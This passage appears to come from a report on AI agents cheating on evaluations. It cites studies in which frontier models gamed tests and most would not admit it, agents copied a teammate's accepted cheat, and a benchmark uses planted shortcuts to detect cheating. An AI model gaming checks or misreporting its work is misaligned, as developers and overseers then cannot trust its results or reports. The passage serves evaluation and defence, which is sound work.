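The rates apply only to these scenarios, and some are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, though the gap between them and the worst models is clear. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but, as Faisal notes, also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It did not ask human raters to judge the cheats, so nobody knows how many they would have approved.

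Auditors need to check whether an agent cheated, because it may not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

How the developer describes the check may also affect whether agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer who catches a cheat should therefore delete it from any record that other agents can read, rather than just mark it as rejected.

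*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the idea of hidden test items to agents. The benchmark contains planted shortcuts, and a program can detect when an agent uses one, so the measurement doesn't depend on a person or an AI judge noticing. This method reveals only the kinds of cheating that someone anticipated. To find others, the developer has to read a sample of the agents' full records, including those of runs that passed every test. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has urged evaluators to analyse such records for cheating and publish what they find.
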